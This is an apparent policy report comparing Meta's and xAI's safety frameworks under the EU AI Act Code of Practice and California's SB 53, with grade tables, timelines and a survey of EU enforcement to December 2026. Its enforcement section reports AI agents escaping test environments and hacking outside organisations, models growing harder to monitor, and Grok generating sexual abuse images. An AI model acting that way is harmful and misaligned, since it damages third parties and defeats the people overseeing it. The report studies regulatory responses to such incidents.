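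Meta may have scored higher than Mistral and xAI partly because it cooperated with the researchers. Meta wrote its own report, while Stanford's team compiled those on Mistral, xAI and Midjourney (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Cooperation cannot be the whole explanation, because the team also compiled Anthropic's report and Anthropic reached the middle group.

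The Stanford scores are weak evidence of the Code's effect because they cover Llama 4, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium 3, which all came out before the Code. They are more useful as a baseline. Companies that went on to sign were not steadily becoming more open. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points and OpenAI's by 14, while the score of Meta, which did not sign, fell by 29. Changes to the indicators may explain part of the decline.

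### Grades that newer documents have overtaken

By the end of 2026, the grades for Meta were more current than those for xAI.

| Subject | Latest outside grade | What the grade is based on | Later documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's framework | C- | The April 2026 version | None found |
| Meta's risk assessment | D+ | Muse Spark | Reports on Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1; Muse Glimmer's model card |
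| xAI's framework | D | The August 2025 version | The December 2025 and June 2026 versions |
| xAI's risk assessment | D- | Evidence up to 3 June 2026 | Model cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 |

xAI had published its December framework five months before the Index's cut-off date, but the Future of Life Institute still used the August text. The June framework took effect after that date. No outside grade for it has come to light, although SaferAI, the non-profit whose indicators the Index uses for safety frameworks, updated its own ratings in July 2026 and may have included it.

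The June text addresses some of the reviewers' criticism. They objected that nothing connected xAI's thresholds to its release decisions, and xAI now promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. xAI has also added harmful manipulation to its list of risks. Other objections still apply, since the text does not identify who makes the release decision or provide for an audit. A new grade for thresholds might well be lower, because the August version had two numerical limits and the June version has none.

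Before April 2026, Meta's framework did not cover loss of control or specify who approved a release. It now does both, so a low grade from reviewers in 2025 on either point no longer describes Meta's policy.

### Why the grades cannot isolate the Code's effect

The table above compares only six companies. Meta is the only one that refused the whole Code, and xAI is the only one that signed just one chapter. Their grades could therefore be due to something else unusual about each company, such as Meta's social networks or Musk's control of xAI.

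Companies also chose whether to sign. ALLAI's view that the safety chapter largely formalised existing practice at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggests that signing required relatively little change from them. If so, companies with good frameworks may have been more willing to sign, and signing may not have improved those frameworks.

The graders could examine only public documents and what companies chose to tell them, not the unredacted frameworks and Model Reports that signatories send to the AI Office. A signatory that kept every safety commitment could therefore score badly, and a company could score well by publishing a great deal while neglecting duties that outsiders cannot see.

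The criteria are also tied to the Code. The Index's reviewers received sheets that placed the Code's measures next to each company's practices. The Future of Life Institute told them to treat these measures as context, not as a marking scheme. Even so, a company that manages a risk adequately by a different method may look deficient to a reviewer who sees its practices beside the Code's measures.

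Finally, non-signatories are a poor control group if the Code influences them too. If the Code led signatories to improve their frameworks and Meta then copied some of the improvements, the remaining difference between Meta and the signatories would understate the Code's effect.

Comparing each company's current documents with its earlier ones avoids some of these problems, because the company stays the same. But anything else that changed in the meantime could also explain the revisions, most importantly a new law in California.

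### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Meta's framework. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the law, the framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its internal governance, and how it reviews risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. A catastrophic risk is one where the model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or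 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code mainly requires signatories to send theirs to the AI Office. California's law is therefore the more obvious initial explanation for why Meta and xAI have made theirs public. It does not explain why they wrote frameworks, since both had promised to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and published a first version or draft in February 2025, before either set of rules was final.

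| Date | Rules | Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code published | |
| 14 July 2025 | | Meta updates its framework to version 1.1 |
| 18 July 2025 | | Meta refuses to sign the Code |
| 31 July 2025 | | xAI announces that it will sign the safety chapter |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin to apply | |
| 20 August 2025 | | xAI's first finished framework |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | |
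| 30 December 2025 | | xAI revises its framework |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| 7 April 2026 | | Meta's version 2 |
| 30 June 2026 | | xAI's new framework takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement begins | |

xAI's two revisions each preceded a deadline, but Meta's dates fit neither set of rules so well. Version 1.1 appeared four days after the final Code, but it still tested whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and left the decision to an unnamed leadership team. Version 2 came three months after California's law took effect and four months before EU enforcement. It is dated the day before Meta launched Muse Spark, so the launch probably determined the timing. That leaves open where Meta found the new content.

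### What the wording suggests

The texts are better evidence than the dates, because some features appear in only one of the two sets of rules.

| Feature | Points to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's compute threshold of 10^26 | California | The EU's presumption starts at 10^25 |
| Meta's summaries for authorities on internal use | California | SB 53 requires such summaries; the Code has no separate report |
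| Meta's "substantially contribute" test | California, weakly | SB 53 uses "materially contribute" |
| Meta's rule on when to review its framework | The Code | Nearly identical wording |
| xAI's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries (December 2025) | California | xAI took it from the law |
| xAI's four risk domains (June 2026) | The Code | xAI cites the Code; SB 53 does not cover manipulation |
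| xAI's Security Goal (June 2026) | The Code | The Code requires one |
| Loss of control as a risk area at Meta | Either | Both sets of rules cover it |
| Meta's four criteria for including a risk | Neither | They predate both |
| Removal of xAI's numerical thresholds | Neither | Both ask for thresholds |

Meta explains "substantially contribute" as being "a material factor", which is close to the wording of California's definition of catastrophic risk. Lawyers use such terms widely, so the resemblance could be a coincidence. The resemblance is clearer in Meta's planned channel for employees, which covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. California's law uses the same phrase for the reports it protects. New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar provisions, so some of these features may reflect American state law more broadly.

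The clearest sign that Meta drew on the Code is its rule on reviewing its framework. California's SB 53 also requires a yearly review, which could explain why Meta has such a rule, but not why the wording follows the Code. Google DeepMind, a full signatory, has a similar rule in its framework of 17 April 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta published its version ten days earlier, so it cannot have copied that text, and the Code is a more likely source for both companies.

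California's SB 53 explains much less of xAI's June 2026 framework, which lists harmful manipulation and cites the Code, though SB 53 requires neither. The law also makes the framework's missing thresholds harder to defend. Under the Code, xAI could have put them in the confidential copy for the AI Office, but SB 53 requires the published framework to describe how a developer defines and assesses its thresholds, with limited room for redaction. The June text therefore looks incomplete under both the Code and SB 53 unless xAI publishes a separate document for California.

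Anthropic has a separate document of this kind, a Frontier Compliance Framework last updated in March 2026. It covers the Code's four specified risks and also uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. One document can therefore satisfy both sets of rules, and a feature that both sets call for cannot be attributed to either one alone.

Anthropic's document may also have influenced xAI's. Anthropic decides whether a risk is acceptable by reviewing its "risk tiers for each systemic risk category", and xAI's framework, which came three months later, uses the same seven words. Both companies may have used a common template. But Anthropic defines two tiers for each of the four risks and xAI defines none, so xAI may have copied the sentence without the tiers it refers to.

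## Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission warned non-signatories in its FAQ that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, and by early December it had confirmed two rounds of requests. The only developers it has named as recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, are full signatories of the Code. It has not announced any steps against Meta or xAI under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It is investigating X over images made with Grok, but under a different law.

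### The powers in Articles 91 to 93

| Article | Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request for information | Demand documents and answers |
| 92 | Model evaluation | Test the model itself or have independent experts do so |
| 93 | Corrective measures | Request that the developer fix a breach or reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fines | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

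Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The developer's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

This power matters more for Meta than for signatories, because the AI Office may need it to obtain documents from Meta that signatories have promised to send without being asked.

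The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That title could lead a developer to think a reply is optional. Under separate rules for AI systems, according to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, and a developer "shall supply the information requested". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a repeat request before any fine for failing to answer, so a developer that doesn't reply would probably get a second chance.

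The Commission could use an evaluation under Article 92 to answer questions it cannot settle from documents, such as whether a patient attacker could get dangerous biological advice from Muse Spark. It is preparing for such evaluations. In September it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

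Outsiders can also prompt an inquiry. A company that builds products on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, for instance over missing documentation. Mondaq expects these complaints to become more important in enforcement. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Meta has had outside developers as customers for Muse Spark since July 2026, so they can now complain about Meta whether or not it signs the Code.

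### The first requests in August

Published accounts date the first information requests to either 24 or 29 August. The AI Office almost certainly sent them on Monday 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives that date, and Euractiv reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. Borak (2026) covered them the same day in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

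Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29–30 August, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Mondaq may have taken its date of 29 August from her post. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported.

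The AI Office asked about two subjects:

| | Safety requests | Copyright requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers with no training-data summary or no informal contact with the AI Office |
| Main questions | How they protect models from theft by people or by AI; how much access they give outside evaluators; what they do with outside safety advice; how they monitor use after release | How they comply with EU copyright rules; what data they used for training |
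| Main duties concerned | Article 55 | Article 53(1)(c) and (d) |

The number of companies in each group is less certain. Euractiv and Mondaq report that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies. But in October, Virkkunen said that the safety requests went to about ten companies and the copyright requests to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to about 30, which fits the Commission's total. The groups may also overlap, since Mätzler writes that developers of systemic-risk models received "additional" questions on Article 55. In that case, more than 30 companies could have received general questions, and about ten of those could also have received the safety questions.

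### Outside evaluation as a legal duty

Virkkunen said in the same October interview that the safety requests came with guidance on how outside evaluation should be done. In November she told Portuguese journalists that the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

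The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the Code, not Article 55. Virkkunen was speaking to reporters and may have been simplifying, so her remark is weak evidence of the Commission's legal position. But if the AI Office takes the same view in its decisions, a measure from the voluntary Code will become a condition of compliance for everyone. Ebers feared this outcome when he argued that the Code would shape how the Commission reads the Act.

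Mätzler similarly writes that the AI Office expects developers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act itself requires developers outside the Code to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not with the Code's chapters. The quoted wording is Mätzler's, not the AI Office's, but it suggests how a lawyer who handles such requests understands them.

Meta could answer these questions fairly well by pointing to its practice, because Irregular and Apollo Research both tested Muse Spark. Its framework would help less, since it promises outside involvement only "where appropriate". xAI committed to outside evaluation by signing the safety chapter, but its June 2026 framework does not mention outside evaluation, and its model cards do not name the evaluators who took part. The AI Office can ask xAI for the evaluators' names and reports without first showing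 that the Act itself requires them.

### Whether Meta or xAI received a request

Neither the Commission nor the two companies have said publicly whether Meta or xAI received a request in August. Meta, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from Euractiv, which does not mention xAI. The Commission first identified recipients on 9 October, when Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

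Virkkunen's other statements are hard to reconcile. In August she told Euractiv that the request did not go to every developer, because the AI Office had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. In November she said the request had gone to all the main AI companies and that all had replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

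If the November statement is accurate, Meta and xAI probably received the safety questions. Both develop models that compete with the best, and a list of about ten companies could include them alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers. However, "all the main companies" is vague, and the August statement does not rule out that the AI Office dealt with one or both of them informally.

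The copyright requests are less likely to have reached Meta and xAI, because both had published training-data summaries for their newest models by July. This is less certain for xAI, which has no known summary for Grok 4.1, 4.20 or 4.3, and the AI Office could have asked about those models. Much depends on how the AI Office chose the recipients, and reports differ. Euractiv reports that it contacted developers that had published no summary or had ignored informal inquiries about copyright. Mondaq reports that both conditions had to apply. If so, a developer could have avoided a formal request by responding to the inquiries.

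### The November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents during the summer. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had disclosed the same month that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

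Both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before making them public. The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that officials confirmed this on 31 July but left open whether they would follow up more formally. The Commission therefore moved from informal contact to general questions, and then to questions about particular incidents, in just over three months.

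According to DN, the AI Office wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). OpenAI had itself reported this problem with GPT-6 Astra (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*).

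Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the AI Office a full picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, a reporting duty has limited value even if developers follow it strictly, because deadlines under the Code start only when a developer learns that its model was involved.

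Some press coverage had already linked the requests to the incidents, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises that article as saying that the AI Office wrote to the two companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. But Virkkunen's words in the summary describe the general subjects of the August requests, and she later dated the questions about specific incidents to 6 November.

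Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree on whether the AI Act covers such incidents at all. The duties fall on companies that put models on the EU market, and a model under test may not be there yet. However, Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its release or use. Mentioning development would make little sense if the duty ignored everything before release. This argument is stronger for a model that the developer later releases than for one that never leaves the laboratory.

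The answer matters to Meta because Muse Spark 1.1 also hacked an outside service during testing. Borak lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose hacking incidents preceded the August requests. There are no reports that the AI Office sent Meta similar follow-up questions.

### Signature status, incidents or missing documents

The evidence so far fits some explanations of the AI Office's choices better than others.

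| Possible reason for scrutiny | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Not signing the Code | The FAQ's warning; some Chinese recipients may be non-signatories | The only named recipients are full signatories |
| An advanced model | Safety requests went to developers of the most advanced models | Copyright requests went to other developers too |
| An incident | The November questions concern incidents | No known follow-up with Meta |
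| Missing documents | Copyright requests went to developers without summaries | The safety requests had a different basis |

The Commission has not cited whether a company signed the Code as a reason for any of these requests. Its stated reasons were advanced capabilities and missing information in August, and incidents in November. Before its powers began, it had also put pressure on Anthropic, which had signed the Code. When Anthropic was slow to give EU bodies access to its Claude Mythos model, a spokesman said the Commission would use the new powers to obtain it "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

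The November questions are the closest thing to a fair test of the FAQ's warning, because models from two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one non-signatory, Meta, had all broken into outside systems. The AI Office is known to have questioned only the signatories. But the incidents differed in scale and cause. OpenAI's involved hundreds of agents and Anthropic's involved three organisations, while Meta's happened largely because a testing supplier had left its systems exposed. The AI Office may also have questioned Meta without announcing it. Virkkunen said that other companies had also had incidents, but did not name them.

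The warning could still prove accurate. It concerned the number and detail of requests a non-signatory would receive over a model's lifetime, which are not public, and four months is too short to judge either. The "increased trust" that the Commission promised signatories might become visible only later, if the Commission accepts an explanation from Google that it would not accept from Meta without raw test results.

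So far, Meta has faced no visible consequences for refusing to sign the Code of Practice, and xAI has gained no visible advantage from signing one chapter. Building one of the most advanced models and then losing control of it has drawn questions more reliably than refusing to sign.

### The investigation of X over Grok

The Commission has been formally investigating X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, since January 2026. It opened the investigation after sexually explicit images of real people, made with Grok, appeared on X. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* cites the case as an example of the Commission using digital laws other than the AI Act against risks from generative AI.

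Users had been able to ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The largest platforms must identify and reduce the risks of their services, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely connected to it. The investigation was still open in early December.

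The case concerns X's duties as a platform under the Digital Services Act, so it cannot show whether xAI meets its duties as a developer under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Even if the Commission finds that X should have included Grok in its risk reports, it will not have examined whether xAI's Model Reports were adequate.

It is also debatable whether the images were a systemic risk under the AI Act. They violated fundamental rights and spread widely through X, which fits part of the definition. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler tools can produce fake nudes. It is unclear from the public record whether the model that made the images was a systemic-risk model.

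The case is still relevant to xAI's promise under the Code to look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones. Given the scandal's size, the AI Office has good reason to ask whether xAI considered such images and why it did or did not treat them as a systemic risk. xAI's June 2026 framework, written months after the investigation began, does not discuss them. This suggests that xAI's search for other risks was weak, but the company could have explained its reasoning in a confidential document.

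Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises systems built by the developer of the underlying model and systems built into the largest platforms. Grok appears to be both. If Grok produced such images again, the AI Office could therefore act under the AI Act without proving a systemic risk.

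On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also sent Meta a request for information about "nudification" apps on its services. It sent similar requests to Google Play, Google Search and Apple's App Store. All of these requests fall under the Digital Services Act as well, and the one to Meta concerns its platforms, so they are not evidence of action over the Muse models.

### How firmly to enforce the rules

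By early December, the Commission had not announced any model evaluation, corrective measure or fine under the rules for general-purpose models. It was still analysing the answers to its August requests for information. Virkkunen told ECO that such requests always come first and that formal investigations could follow.

Several civil-society groups and researchers want the Commission to move faster. Before its enforcement powers took effect, they urged it in an open letter to use them "with confidence and resolve" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, argued that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. In November, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, two members of the European Parliament and others signed another open letter, asking EU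 leaders to ensure that the Commission uses all its powers if needed, including fines and removal from the market.

Touzet also warned against waiting for a visible incident before looking at biological risks or loss of control. Her warning applies to Meta and xAI because outsiders can't easily check their claims about the biological risks of Muse Spark and Grok 4.6, and no known incident has drawn attention to those claims. If the AI Office mostly responds to incidents in the news, it may focus on cyberattacks and leave the claims unchecked.

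The US government, by contrast, is pressing the EU not to penalize American companies. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A fine for Meta under the AI Act could in theory reach about $6 billion, so it might provoke an even stronger reaction. Vergnolle describes similar US pressure over the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission is investigating X.

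There is no public evidence that this pressure has delayed a decision under the AI Act. The Commission sent the August requests about a month after Trump's threat, and American companies were among the recipients. But requesting information carries little political risk for the Commission, so the requests are weak evidence that it would fine an American company. The US midterm elections may have eased the pressure somewhat. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the Commission hopes for an international agreement on AI now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress.

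The AI Office also has limited staff. It had 145 employees in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. If the safety team did nothing but examine the roughly ten companies that received the safety requests, it would have:

38 ÷ 10 ≈ 4 people per company

Non-signatories could take up a disproportionate share of the AI Office's time, because it must also judge whether their own measures are adequate. Touzet recommends that the office concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. That group would include Meta and xAI if the office ranks their newest models among the most capable.

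Even with more staff, the AI Office would still depend on what developers choose to tell it. The November letter asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, for example about computing power and test results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Martino Lena argues that access alone is not enough, because developers also make value judgements that look like technical choices, such as when to stop testing or what counts as safe. She proposes a public list of the points where developers make these judgements, so that each developer has to explain its decisions and the AI Office can compare them.

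Meta's choice of example refusal rates for its biological safeguards is a decision of this kind. But Martino Lena would add her list to the next version of the Code, so Meta could decline to follow it. xAI would be bound only if the list became part of the safety chapter and xAI signed the new version.
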